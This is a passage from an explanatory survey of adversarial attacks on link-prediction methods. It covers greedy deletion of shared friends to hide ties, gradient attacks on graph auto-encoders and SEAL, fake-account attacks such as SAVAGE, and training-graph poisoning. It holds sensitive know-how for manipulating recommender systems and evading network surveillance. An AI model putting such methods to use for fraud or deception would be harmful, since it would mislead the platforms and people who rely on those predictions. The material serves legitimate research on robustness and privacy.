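If $F$ is submodular and never falls as the attacker deletes more, greedy deletion achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978, and the argument is short. Let OPT be the reduction from the best $k$ deletions. At any point, making all of those deletions as well would bring the total to at least OPT, so together they are worth at least the remaining gap, $\text{OPT} - F(S)$. By submodularity, at least one of them is then worth $1/k$ of the gap on its own. The greedy choice gains at least that much, so each step leaves at most $1 -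 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ steps

$$\text{OPT} - F(S) \;\le\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k \text{OPT} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{e}\,\text{OPT} .$$

With ten deletions, $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35, so greedy deletion achieves at least 65% of the best reduction. The guarantee applies only to the reduction, and the remaining score can be several times the lowest possible. If the total score is 100 and the best attack would lower it to 10, greedy deletion is guaranteed to reduce it by only about 59, which could leave about 41.

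Zhou and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for the total common neighbours score of any set of hidden ties, and for the total Katz score. For the other local indices, the guarantee applies only to an upper bound on the score. Their divisors change as the attacker deletes links, so the method fixes each divisor at the smallest value the budget could produce. The Sørensen index, for example, is twice the number of shared friends divided by the sum of the two friend counts. For Ana and Ben it is 6/9, and with a budget of two deletions the upper bound is 6/7. After the attacker deletes two links to different shared friends, the score and the bound are both 2/7. With many hidden ties, the bound can stay above the score even after the budget is used up, because the calculation assumes that the whole budget goes to each tie.

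Commute time has no such guarantee. Zhou and colleagues found counterexamples showing that effective resistance isn't submodular, so they approximate it by $1/d(u) + 1/d(v)$, where $d(u)$ and $d(v)$ are the two people's friend counts. This works well in some kinds of large network. Under this approximation, an attacker hiding a single tie should make all the deletions at the end with fewer friends. Ana should therefore make them, but dropping C or F changes the formula's value by the same amount, even though dropping F would raise her Jaccard score with Ben.

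### How much protection hardness gives

These hardness results concern finding the best possible attack in the worst case, and an evader usually needs much less, so an analyst can't rely on them to stop an attack. Analysts often predict a link when the score reaches some threshold. If the threshold for Jaccard were 0.4, Ana could hide the tie with one deletion, since dropping any of C, D or E lowers the score to 0.33. When there are only a few ties and shared friends, an attacker who wants the best attack can often find it by trying every option.

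In a follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction*, Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik (2019) prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard for a single tie under all nine local indices. The hardness comes from their assumption that, when several attacks hide the tie equally well, the attacker chooses the one that does least damage to the analyst's other predictions. Under common neighbours, for example, Ana and Ben's tie is hidden equally well whichever of them drops C, but the choice may affect other pairs that the analyst is studying. The result is narrow because a real attacker has no reason to consider those other pairs.

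Unless vertex cover has a fast solution, no efficient tool can find, for every large group, the fewest contacts to give up in order to hide all the ties it wants hidden. Some groups will give up more contacts than necessary, or reach their limit with a few ties still exposed.

### Closed-triad removal and open-triad creation

Waniek and colleagues propose two simple rules that people could apply on an ordinary social networking site. The first, closed-triad removal, looks for triangles made up of a hidden tie and two visible links. It counts how many of these triangles include each visible link, removes the link with the highest count, and repeats until it reaches the limit on removals. If Ana wants to hide her ties with both Ben and Ivo, and D is friends with all three, her link to D is in two triangles, so she removes it first. She could find such people on Facebook by checking the lists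 of mutual friends.

The rule does not account for how many friends a shared friend has. If Ana wants to hide only her tie to Ben, her links to C, D and E each have a count of one, so the rule could choose any of them. Choosing E lowers the resource allocation score only from 0.62 to 0.60. The exact method for one tie chooses C, which lowers the score to 0.12.

Open-triad creation adds links. Ana befriends someone like K, who isn't a friend of Ben's but has many friends whom Ana doesn't know. This lowers her score with Ben under the indices that divide by friend counts. Ana also gains a shared friend with each of K's friends, and K gains one with each of Ana's, so other pairs may overtake Ana and Ben in the ranking. The new friend must not be Ben's friend too, because a shared friend makes the tie between Ana and Ben more visible, as when Ana befriends G. *How to Hide One’s Relationships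 from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the study, adds this condition to the rule's definition, though the algorithm in the preprint already enforced it.

The example suggests why removing ties works better than adding them. Dropping all three shared friends brings every local score to zero, which adding friends can't do. Ana would need three new friends unknown to Ben to lower the Jaccard score to 3/9, the same as dropping C alone. New friends don't lower the common neighbours, resource allocation or Adamic–Adar scores at all, so under those measures the tie falls in the ranking only if other pairs overtake it.

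Adding a friend can sometimes raise the hidden tie's rank under Jaccard, although Waniek and colleagues argue that it can only lower it. Suppose a person X is friends only with D and E. X's Jaccard score with Ana is 2/4, the same as Ben's. When Ana befriends K, Ben's score falls to 3/7 = 0.43 and X's falls further, to 2/5 = 0.40, so Ben moves ahead of X. If K belongs to a separate circle with fifty members, K's friends share only K with Ana and score at most 1/5 with her, so they don't overtake Ben, and the tie is slightly more exposed than before.

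The removal rule is also much faster than the addition rule. In random networks of up to 100,000 people, with 100 ties to hide and a limit of 400 changes, Waniek and colleagues found that removal took at most a millisecond, while addition took almost three hours.

### Tests on a telephone network

The largest test used a network of 248,763 customers of a European phone operator, with 829,725 links representing calls between pairs of customers. For each of the nine local indices, Waniek and colleagues selected the 1,000 links with the highest scores. They hid one link at a time and let one of the two people it connected make ten changes near the hidden link.

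They measured the results with AUC and average precision, counting only the hidden tie as a true link, so the AUC responds to an attack on a single tie, unlike in the usual test with many hidden links. The AUC equals the share of other unlinked pairs that score lower than the hidden tie, with equal scores counted as half. The average precision is 1 divided by the tie's rank, again with an adjustment for equal scores.

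Closed-triad removal lowered both measures. Open-triad creation had a smaller effect on average precision and none on AUC, and alternating between the two rules gave no extra benefit. How the two measures are defined explains much of this pattern. The network has about 31 billion unlinked pairs. If new friendships push twenty pairs above a tie ranked 10th, average precision falls from 0.10 to 0.03, but AUC changes by less than a billionth. Removing the last shared friend has a far larger effect, because the tie's score falls to zero and it joins the many pairs that share no friends. Its AUC is then at most 0.5, the level expected by chance.

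In the published version, Waniek and colleagues repeated the test on a different set of ties. They chose ten people at random from those with at least nine contacts, hid three of each person's ties, and allowed five changes. They did this for five different sets of ties per person, for 50 trials in all. Removing links was again much more effective, and adding them had a negligible effect, although this time the rule could add only friends of friends, who are more likely than strangers to accept a request.

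Deleting five contacts barely changes a network of 829,725 links, but it can be a serious loss for the person who does it. Customers in this network have fewer than seven contacts on average. A person with nine contacts who hides three and drops five is left with one visible contact. Waniek and colleagues set the minimum at nine contacts so that nobody would end up completely disconnected.

### Smaller networks and random changes

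Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on artificial networks and on a Facebook network of 786 people and 12,291 links, with 20 ties to hide. They used two baselines: random deletion near the hidden ties and a version of the triangle-counting rule. Random deletion did poorly under every index. The triangle rule's results varied by index, as expected, because it ignores how connected the shared friends are. For Katz and commute time, the new methods did significantly better than the triangle rule. For resource allocation and Sørensen, a relatively small number of deletions lowered the scores considerably. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the total score stayed within 20% of its original value, so the method was closer to the optimum on these networks than the theory guarantees.

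Waniek and colleagues also tested both rules on nine smaller real networks, including three Facebook fragments and three terrorist networks. Removal again worked better, but the budgets were very large. In each network, the researchers hid at least ten ties and allowed four changes per tie. This allowed up to 40 changes in the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, which has 17 people and 63 links.

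In both versions of the study, hiding was harder in larger and sparser networks. This is probably because almost all pairs in such a network have no friends in common, so a pair with even one shared friend stays near the top of the ranking. In a small, dense network, many pairs share several friends, so a pair whose number of shared friends falls from five to two drops below many others.

Waniek and colleagues also compared their rules with random changes to the same sets of links, using five changes to hide three ties. Random changes were much less effective and often left the ties more exposed than before. Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, showed online participants networks of 15 people and asked them to hide a link by choosing three of eight possible changes. The participants did about as well as random choice and clearly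 worse than an algorithm. They had no training, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do if they were first told to drop shared friends.

### What the seeker may still know

Ana's plan requires her to know who Ben's friends are, which may be difficult if he isn't cooperating. Waniek and colleagues also point out that a seeker who keeps the network's history can restore the links she deleted. Against such a seeker, she would have had to avoid creating the links in the first place, for example by never making the phone calls.

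The extreme case is a person with no visible links. In *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, Bingham (2026) studied leaked records of offshore companies and treated 84,172 known ownership links as the ties to recover. In 20.6% of them, the owner had no other link in the data. Bingham proves that no method that uses only the network's structure can tell such an owner apart from other unconnected people, and the measured AUC for these owners was exactly 0.5. The AUC was 0.56 for owners with one remaining link and 0.96 for those with more than 40.

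Owners could stay hidden without being completely isolated. In the Pandora Papers, one of the five leaks in the data, many owners had other links, but those links rarely led to the company they owned within a few steps. Recovery was about chance for these owners as well. Ana would be in a similar position if she dropped C, D and E but kept F, and F had no connection to Ben's friends.

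## Attacks on neural networks that predict links

An attacker can work out on paper how removing a friendship will change a similarity index, because the formula is fixed and public. A neural network scores links using thousands of learned weights that nobody can read as a formula, but an attacker with a copy of the model can still compute gradients or test changes one at a time. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried both methods on two neural predictors, the graph auto-encoder and SEAL.

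### The graph auto-encoder

Kipf and co-workers proposed the graph auto-encoder, which encodes each node of a network as an embedding and then decodes pairs of embeddings back into links. Chen and colleagues used a version that has no information about the nodes except their links, so each node starts as a one-hot vector.

The model first links every node to itself, so that a node's own vector counts along with those of its neighbours. It then gives the link between $i$ and $j$ the weight

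$$\bar A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(k_i+1)(k_j+1)}},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$. Pairs with no link get a weight of 0. Well-connected nodes therefore have less influence on each of their neighbours. Ana has four visible friends, so C, who has two friends, gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{5 \times 3} = 0.26$ in her embedding, while E, who has 50, gets only 0.06.

The model computes all the embeddings at once, as the rows of a matrix $Z$:

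$$Z = \bar A \,\text{ReLU}(\bar A W_0)\, W_1 .$$

$W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each multiplication by $\bar A$ is a graph convolution, which combines neighbours' vectors, and this model uses two.

The predicted probability of a link between $i$ and $j$ is the sigmoid (another name for the logistic function) of the product of their embeddings:

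$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i \cdot z_j}} .$$

If Ana's embedding is (1.2, 0.5) and Ben's is (0.8, −0.3), the product is 0.96 − 0.15 = 0.81 and the probability is 0.69. The model predicts a link when the probability is above 0.5, which happens when the product is positive. To hide the tie, an attacker has to make the product negative.

Unlinked pairs are far more common than linked ones, so a model could do well on most of the training data by never predicting a link. To prevent this, the loss function weights each real link by a factor $w$, the ratio of absent to present links. For the full Facebook network, $w$ is about 91.

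### The iterative gradient attack

Chen and colleagues published their iterative gradient attack, IGA, in October 2018. They first train the auto-encoder on the clean network. Then they repeatedly flip the link that, according to the gradient, would most increase the target link's loss, recomputing the gradient after each flip. A fraudster who wants a site to recommend him to a stranger could use the same procedure with the loss for an absent link, $-\ln(1-p)$, which grows as the link's predicted probability $p$ rises.

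The budget for each target link is its link degree, the number of other links at its two ends. Ana has four visible friends and Ben has five, so the budget for the link between them would be nine, enough to remove all nine friendships. The average link degree on Facebook is 190.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of IGA. In the unlimited version, the attacker can change any link in the network, as a company could before publishing its data. In the single-node version, the attacker can change only one of the two people's links, so Ana could carry out the attack without Ben.

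They compared IGA with random changes and with DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), a heuristic that Waniek and co-workers devised for hiding communities. The version adapted to a single tie uses half of the allowed changes to delete links at the tie's two ends and half to connect those ends to distant nodes. It does not use the model's gradients.

The 52.84% success rate on the Facebook network, mentioned earlier, is for the unlimited attack. The single-node attack hid only 22.74% of the target links from the auto-encoder, DICE hid 0.33%, and random changes hid none. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 299 targets, of which DICE hid one. The unlimited attack succeeded on 56.20% of targets in a network of scientists who write papers together and 69.52% in a network of yeast proteins.

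Most of these successful attacks needed more than a few changes. With three changes, IGA hid 67.57% of the co-authorship links with a link degree of 2 or 3, but only 9.52% of those with a degree above 30. In the yeast network the rates were 33.93% and zero, and in the Facebook network three changes hid no links.

### Which links counted as targets

Chen and colleagues also tested other predictors on the altered networks. DeepWalk and node2vec learn embeddings from random walks through the network, and the rest are hand-made indices. The Facebook results look far worse for these predictors than for the one IGA was built to attack.

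| Predictor | Accuracy before attack | IGA, any link | IGA, one person's links | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph auto-encoder | 99.86% | 52.84% | 22.74% | 0.33% |
| DeepWalk | 92.70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Common neighbours | 31.37% | 100% | 100% | 98.92% |
| Resource allocation | 44.77% | 100% | 100% | 90.77% |
| Katz | 10.01% | 100% | 100% | 81.25% |

The common-neighbours predictor missed more than two thirds of the links before any attack, so the meaning of a "100%" success rate depends on which links were targets. Chen and colleagues define the success rate as a share of "all target links" but don't define the targets for each predictor. Judging by their results, they appear to have counted only links that the predictor had found on the clean network. In the co-authorship network, for example, an index using short random walks had an accuracy of 38.32%, which matches 105 links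 out of 274. The single-node attack's success rate against it was 98.10%, which matches 103 out of 105 but no whole number out of 274. For common neighbours on Facebook, the DICE result matches 92 out of 93.

Chen and colleagues also tested the indices on all unlinked pairs, but the neural predictors on only a small part of them. To count as found by an index, a link presumably had to rank near the top of millions of pairs, so a modest fall in its score would hide it. To hide a link from the auto-encoder, the attack had to push its probability below 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that the auto-encoder is the most robust of their predictors, but part of the gap may come from this difference in the tests.

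They also conclude that the single-node attack outperforms the unlimited one. This is true for DeepWalk on the co-authorship network, where the single-node attack succeeded on 100% of targets and the unlimited attack on 76.83%. But the single-node attack did much worse against the auto-encoder on all three networks. An unlimited attacker can make any change that a single-node attacker can, so with a perfect search it would never do worse. The DeepWalk result suggests that the changes with the largest gradients in the auto-encoder are not always the best ones against another predictor. In a later test on link prediction, *GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that an unlimited attack usually beat one confined to the links of the two endpoints.

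*GraphAttacker* trains a neural network to generate altered networks, instead of choosing link flips one by one. It hid 56.99% of the Facebook targets from the auto-encoder, barely more than the 55.84% that IGA, an attack from three years earlier, hid in the same comparison. It also changed more links on average.

Three papers on attacking link prediction appeared a month before IGA, although Chen and colleagues describe IGA as the first adversarial attack of this kind. One was by Waniek and colleagues and another by Zhou and colleagues. The third, *Target Defense Against Link-Prediction-Based Attacks via Evolutionary Perturbations*, came from the same college as the IGA team. It hides links from the resource allocation index and also claims to be the first study of its kind. Unlike the attacks in those papers, IGA targets a neural network directly.

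### SEAL

To predict whether $x$ and $y$ are linked, SEAL extracts the part of the network around them and classifies it as "link" or "no link", much as an image classifier labels a photograph.

The piece, called the enclosing subgraph, contains every node within $h$ steps of $x$ or $y$ and the links among those nodes, where $h is usually 1 or 2$. SEAL gives each node a label that describes its position relative to the pair, and can add other information such as the node's attributes. A graph neural network then runs four rounds of convolution on the subgraph, sorts the nodes, keeps a fixed number of them and passes the result through ordinary neural network layers. During training, SEAL removes any link between $x$ and $y$ from the subgraph, because it would reveal whether the two nodes are linked.

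A small piece of the network is often enough because many similarity indices depend mainly on short routes. The theory behind SEAL covers scores of the form

$$H(x,y) = \eta \sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \gamma^l f(x,y,l),$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, $\eta$ is a bounded positive factor and $f$ is a non-negative function of the network. For the Katz index, $\gamma$ is the damping factor $\beta$, $\eta$ is 1, and $f$ counts the routes of $l$ steps. Any node on a route of at most $2h+1$ steps lies within $h$ steps of one end, so the subgraph contains all such routes. With $h=1$ it holds every route of up to three steps.

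The theory also requires $f$ to grow no faster than $\lambda^l$ for some $\lambda < 1/\gamma$. If the subgraph gives the correct terms up to $l=L$, the missing terms add up to at most

$$\eta \sum_{l=L+1}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l = \eta\,\frac{(\gamma\lambda)^{L+1}}{1-\gamma\lambda} .$$

Since $\gamma\lambda$ is below 1 and $L$ grows with $h$, the error shrinks exponentially as the subgraph expands. SEAL can therefore learn to approximate the Katz index from a small subgraph, or learn a different rule that fits the data better.

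### Two greedy attacks on SEAL

Lin, Ji and Li (2020) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* that the usual gradient methods do not apply to SEAL. Flipping a link changes only the adjacency matrix in the auto-encoder, whose one-hot inputs stay the same, but in SEAL it also changes the node labels. If Ana befriends someone two steps away, that person is now one step away and needs a new label, and that person's other friends may enter the subgraph. A gradient for the adjacency matrix treats the labels as fixed, so it misses these discrete changes.

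Lin and colleagues therefore test real changes. Their first attack tries flipping links that have at least one end near the target pair, since any other flip would leave the subgraph unchanged. For each candidate, it extracts the subgraph again, computes the new labels and runs the model. It keeps the flip that most increases the output for the wrong answer relative to the right one, then repeats the search on the altered network. With $h=2$, a network of 332 nodes with about 13 links each has roughly 9,000 candidates for every change. The attacker never changes the target link and rejects any flip that would noticeably alter the network's distribution of link counts.

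The second attack reduces the number of candidates by focusing on shared neighbours. To hide a link, it considers only deletions in the region that the two nodes' neighbourhoods share. To make SEAL predict a false link, it either links a neighbour of one node to the other, or links both nodes to one that neighbours neither. In the latter case it adds both links at once, which avoids the earlier problem of two links that matter only as a pair.

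Lin and colleagues tested the attacks on a US air transport network, a co-authorship network, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and a network of political blogs. In each run they attacked 20 links that SEAL had classified correctly, ten real and ten absent, and averaged the results over five runs. The budget was again the target's link degree.

| Network | Nodes | Full greedy search | Shared-neighbour search | Full search, a quarter of nodes |
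|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air transport | 332 | 96.3% | 98% | 66.3% |
| Co-authorship | 1,589 | 100% | 79% | 97.5% |
| Worm neurons | 297 | 87.5% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 82.5% | 78% | 69.9% |

The shared-neighbour search was up to about ten times as fast and usually lost only a few percentage points, though it lost 21 on the co-authorship network. In one example from that network, adding a single link made SEAL predict a link that did not exist.

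In the last column, the attacker controls a random quarter of the nodes but still sees the whole network and knows all of the model's parameters. This test therefore limits only what the attacker can change, although Lin and colleagues describe their attacks as effective "even with very limited knowledge" of the network.

Links between well-connected nodes were much harder to attack. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the nodes in the air network, the success rate was 91% for targets with a link degree below 30, 65% for those between 31 and 90, and 44% for those of 90 or more, even though this last group had the largest budgets. Two busy airports may share dozens of neighbours, and an attacker who controls a quarter of the nodes can remove only some of those connections.

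### How the attacks transfer to similarity indices

Lin and colleagues then tested other predictors on the altered networks, but only on those altered by the shared-neighbour attack. The table shows the AUC before and after the attack for SEAL and some of the indices. One of these, preferential attachment, scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their neighbour counts.

| Predictor | Air transport | Co-authorship | Worm neurons | Political blogs |
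|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 0.967 → 0.002 | 0.987 → 0.000 | 0.872 → 0.233 | 0.940 → 0.277 |
| Common neighbours | 0.926 → 0.139 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.834 → 0.263 | 0.908 → 0.564 |
| Jaccard | 0.902 → 0.346 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.782 → 0.094 | 0.859 → 0.151 |
| Resource allocation | 0.947 → 0.246 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.853 → 0.152 | 0.916 → 0.400 |
| Katz | 0.910 → 0.780 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.849 → 0.300 | 0.919 → 0.590 |
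| Preferential attachment | 0.843 → 0.827 | 0.631 → 0.178 | 0.745 → 0.703 | 0.899 → 0.881 |

By default, Lin and colleagues compute the AUC on the links under attack. The attacker lowers the scores of the real links and raises those of the absent ones, so a fully successful attack reverses their order and brings the AUC to zero. Even then, the predictor may work almost as well as before on the rest of the network.

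The AUC of preferential attachment barely changed on three of the four networks. Lin and colleagues suspect that this is because the method ignores shared neighbours and only multiplies the two nodes' neighbour counts. If an airport with 40 routes loses two of them, its count falls by only 5%. On the fourth network, the co-authorship network, the AUC fell from 0.631 to 0.178. Nodes there have about 3.5 links on average, so adding or removing one or two changes the product considerably.

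The second attack chooses its changes by counting shared neighbours, so it would probably have damaged the common neighbours index even without SEAL. The IGA results are better evidence of transfer, because IGA chooses links by the auto-encoder's gradients and has no rule about shared neighbours.

A simplified auto-encoder shows why its gradients lead to the same links. Suppose the model has only one graph convolution, no ReLU and no learned weights. Each node's embedding is then its row of $\bar A$, and the product for two unlinked nodes is

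$$z_x \cdot z_y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(k_x+1)(k_y+1)}} \sum_{z \in \Gamma(x) \cap \Gamma(y)} \frac{1}{k_z+1} .$$

The sum is almost the resource allocation index, and the factor in front of it is almost the one in the Salton index. For Ana and Ben, the product is 0.081. If Ana drops C, the friend with the fewest connections, the product falls to 0.023. The same deletion was the best one under resource allocation. A second convolution adds longer routes, as in the Katz index.

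Real auto-encoders also have learned weights, which may explain why they are harder to fool. The product for a pair with no shared friends is zero in the simplified model, but it can be positive in a trained model because the two people's separate circles of friends may have similar learned vectors. If Ana and Ben dropped all their shared friends, every local index would fall to zero, but the auto-encoder might still predict the tie.

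A change that exploits a detail of one formula transfers less well. For example, *Target Defense Against Link-Prediction-Based Attacks via Evolutionary Perturbations* sometimes adds a link between two shared friends, which lowers the resource allocation score by giving each of them one more connection. If C and D became friends, Ana and Ben's score would fall from 0.62 to 0.44, but their number of common neighbours would stay at three. However, the study reports that its best method, an evolutionary search aimed at resource allocation, also worked against other indices.

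*Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found the same kind of transfer when creating false links. Its white-box attack, SAVAGE, makes a graph neural network predict a link between two unconnected nodes. Its changes to the graph also raised the pair's common neighbours score 70-fold, though this ratio can be large just because unconnected nodes often share very few neighbours.

Transfer between neural networks is less certain, judging by work on node classification. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) introduced Nettack, which inspired the greedy search of Lin and colleagues. Changes it found on a simple substitute model worked against all three other models tested, on every dataset. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found mostly weak transfer between such models, except for attacks built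 on a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. An attacker with a substitute model should therefore expect better results against a site that counts shared friends than against one that uses an unfamiliar neural network.

### Attacks on newer predictors

The auto-encoder and SEAL date from the 2010s, and their scores come from networks of at most a few thousand nodes. These scores therefore give little idea of how often an attack would succeed against a current recommender. More recent attacks mostly target other prediction tasks, so their results cannot be added directly to the older tables.

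*IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the iterative gradient attack to predictors that estimate how strong a link is, for example how many messages two people exchange. The attacker leaves every friendship in place and changes only the recorded strengths of other links. Strengths can change by small amounts, so this attack is closer to the image case than adding or removing links is. Someone in Ana's position could send a few more messages to one friend and a few fewer to another.

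The attack targets an auto-encoder that learns which neighbours to attend to and also receives the number of neighbours each pair shares. Pu and colleagues first convert each link's strength $w$ to $e^{-1/w}$, which lies between 0 and 1. One message becomes 0.37, ten become 0.90 and 184 become 0.99, so differences between pairs who exchange many messages almost disappear. For each target link, the attack computes the gradient of the squared prediction error, raises or lowers the strength with the largest gradient, and repeats. It can alter as many links as the target's two endpoints have on average.

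On a network of messages between students at the University of California, Irvine, the root mean squared error of the predicted link strengths rose from 0.187 to 0.313 when the attacker could change any link, and their correlation with the true strengths fell from 0.52 to −0.22. The attack was nearly as effective when the attacker could change only links at one end of the target, with an error of 0.309 and a correlation of −0.12. Random changes raised the error only to 0.190 without this restriction and 0.200 with it. The unrestricted attack had less effect on a co-authorship network, where the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.61.

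The comparison with random changes is not entirely clear. Pu and colleagues allow every method to alter the same number of links, but they describe the size of each change differently. The random attack changes a link's strength by a fixed fraction of its value. For their own attack, the change is proportional to the gradient in the text but a fixed amount in the pseudocode. If their attack made larger changes, part of its advantage would come from the size of the changes and not from the choice of links. The networks altered by their attack also caused larger errors in DeepWalk, node2vec and a graph convolutional network than those altered by the baselines.

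Other recent attacks poison the training data. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) targets the variational graph auto-encoder, which learns a range of likely embeddings for each node instead of a single one. The attack is meant to make the model worse at predicting links in general.

Two attacks from late 2025 target temporal graph neural networks, which learn from timestamped interactions. *LoReTTA* (2025) removes some interactions and inserts false ones before training. Its attacker knows nothing about the model and sees only the training data. In *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025), the attacker trains a substitute model on the same history as the target and uses it to choose which interactions to add or delete. According to the paper, complete knowledge of the past gives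 an upper bound on the attack's effect, because a real attacker might have only part of the record. Both attacks set the number of changes as a fraction of all the links in the network, which would be far more than one member of a large site could make.

The owner of a network can make changes on that scale. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) proposes publishing a newly learned version of the whole network that hides sensitive links while keeping the data useful. Earlier privacy measures were mostly unsuitable because they had no gradient to guide the learning. The owner has to protect many links at once against whichever predictor readers choose to run, which is harder than the task of Chen and colleagues' attacker, who needs to fool one known model about one link.

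## Fake accounts and corrupted training graphs

Few people can edit other members' links, but almost anyone can open a new account. *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* presents SAVAGE, a white-box attack that uses this kind of access to create false links. In its example, a user called Sammy wants to be recommended to Terry, an influencer whose follow would look like an endorsement. Sammy controls one or more existing accounts and can create others. These accounts can follow or unfollow anyone, but they can't make a genuine user follow them. On a site where both sides must agree to a friendship, many of the attack's links would require strangers to accept a request.

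In the model under attack, an account's embedding combines information from the accounts it follows. Sammy can follow the fake accounts and choose whom they follow. After two rounds of convolution, those choices affect Sammy's embedding. Terry's embedding stays the same because the study only attacks pairs that are more than two steps apart. The attack therefore has to change Sammy's embedding until the model predicts that Terry would follow Sammy.

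### A price for each account

Many earlier attacks gave the attacker a fixed budget, which the attacker usually spent in full. SAVAGE instead puts a price on every account and link. Let $P$ be a matrix of changes, with +1 for a link to add, −1 for a link to remove and 0 elsewhere. The attack minimises

$$L(P) = -\ln f(t,s;P) + \beta\,\|A_s - \tilde A_s\|_1 + \gamma\,\|v\|_1 .$$

Here $f(t,s;P)$ is the predicted probability that Terry ($t$) follows Sammy ($s$) after the changes. The second term counts the altered links in Sammy's surroundings by comparing the adjacency matrix before ($A_s$) and after ($\tilde A_s$). The vector $v$ has a 1 for each fake account in use, so the last term counts those accounts. The attacker chooses the weights on these two terms, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, and ignoring the penalty for its links, another account is worth adding if it raises the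 probability from 0.60 to 0.61, because the first term falls by 0.017 while the last rises by only 0.01.

The entries of $P$ must be whole numbers, so gradient descent can't adjust them directly. SAVAGE replaces them with fractions between −1 and 1, adjusts all the fractions together, and rounds them at the end. Entries of 0.5 or more become added links, entries of −0.5 or less become removed links, and the rest become 0. A final step cancels impossible changes, such as adding a link that already exists.

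Fractions help the search find two absent links that only matter together. In the earlier example, the score was $z = 2ab - 1$, and both gradients were zero when $a$ and $b$ were zero. If the search starts from $a = b = 0.3$, each gradient is 0.6, so the search raises both. But rounding can undo the attack. A hundred entries of 0.4 might fool the model as fractions, but SAVAGE then rounds them all to zero.

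The starting values therefore matter. On a synthetic network, the attack succeeded on 90% of pairs with random starting values, 75% with values just above zero and 45% with values near 1. Each figure comes from only 20 pairs, so the first two differ by only three successful attacks.

### How many accounts it took

The main tests used a graph neural network with two convolutions, and an attack counted as successful if the predicted probability rose above 0.6. The baseline was a greedy search adapted from IGA and a similar attack. In the citation networks, the "accounts" are academic papers.

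| Network | Nodes | SAVAGE success | Fake accounts | Greedy success | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 7,500 | 75% | 58 | 60% | 100 |
| Google+ | 6,900 | 80% | 36 | 23% | 50 |
| Wikipedia votes | 7,000 | 100% | 14 | 40% | 50 |
| Citation2 | 10,100 | 85% | 13 | 90% | 50 |
| Arxiv citations | 10,700 | 80% | 36 | 70% | 50 |
| Cora citations | 2,500 | 83% | 48 | 80% | 80 |

SAVAGE used fewer fake accounts on every network and succeeded more often on all but one. Random changes succeeded in at most 15% of attempts. Without the two penalty terms, SAVAGE's success rate on Twitter rose from 75% to 95%, but it used 95 accounts instead of 58. It also altered the distribution of link counts more than the greedy search did, which a site that monitors links might notice.

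These figures are less exact than they look. The study reports testing 20 pairs per network, which cannot give a rate of 83%. For all four versions of SAVAGE, its results for a synthetic network are also almost identical to those for Wikipedia votes, which suggests a copying error.

The success threshold is also easier to meet than Sammy's real goal of appearing on Terry's recommendation list, which shows only the highest-ranked accounts. If the model gave 1% of the 7,500 Twitter accounts a probability above 0.6, Sammy would have about 75 competitors for a place on the list.

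In the transfer tests, the pair's average score after the attack was 93 times as high as before under Jaccard, 61 times under Adamic–Adar, 2.9 times under resource allocation and about 300,000 times under Katz. As with the common neighbours score, these ratios can be large just because the pairs started far apart. The altered links did raise scores under other predictors, but the study didn't check whether Sammy would have entered Terry's list under any of them, so the results don't give a success rate.

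### Training on an altered network

SAVAGE is an evasion attack, but it becomes poisoning if the site later retrains on the network with the fake accounts in it. An attacker who plans for retraining has a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} H\big(\theta^*(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\hat G) = \arg\min_{\theta} J(\theta, \hat G).$$

On the inner level, the site trains its model on the altered network $\hat G$ to get the parameters $\theta^*$. On the outer level, the attacker looks for the altered network that maximizes the harm $H$ from the trained model, for example the number of errors it makes on a set of target links.

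The search is slow because testing each candidate exactly requires retraining the model. Another version of the Cora network has 2,810 papers and about 3.9 million pairs. If training took one minute, testing every flip would take seven and a half years, and a greedy search would have to start again after each change. Training usually also involves chance, so two runs on the same network can give slightly different models, and a single run may not be enough to measure the effect of one link.

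Corrupting a training graph is difficult even with gradients. In an evasion attack, the gradient measures how the output changes while the parameters stay fixed. When the attacker changes the training graph, the gradient also has to account for how retraining would change the parameters, so the attacker has to trace a link's effect through the whole training process.

### Avoiding the retraining

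DeepWalk gives similar embeddings to nodes that often appear close together on its random walks. Adding or removing a link changes which walks are possible, but an attacker can't compute a gradient through the random sampling of walks. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) presents a shortcut that avoids this problem.

The shortcut relies on a result by Qiu and co-workers. Under certain assumptions, running DeepWalk is equivalent to approximating a particular matrix, whose entries compare how often short walks connect two nodes with how often chance would connect them. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$ of this matrix measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it. The best embeddings with $K$ numbers per node capture the $K$ strongest patterns, and the training loss is what remains:

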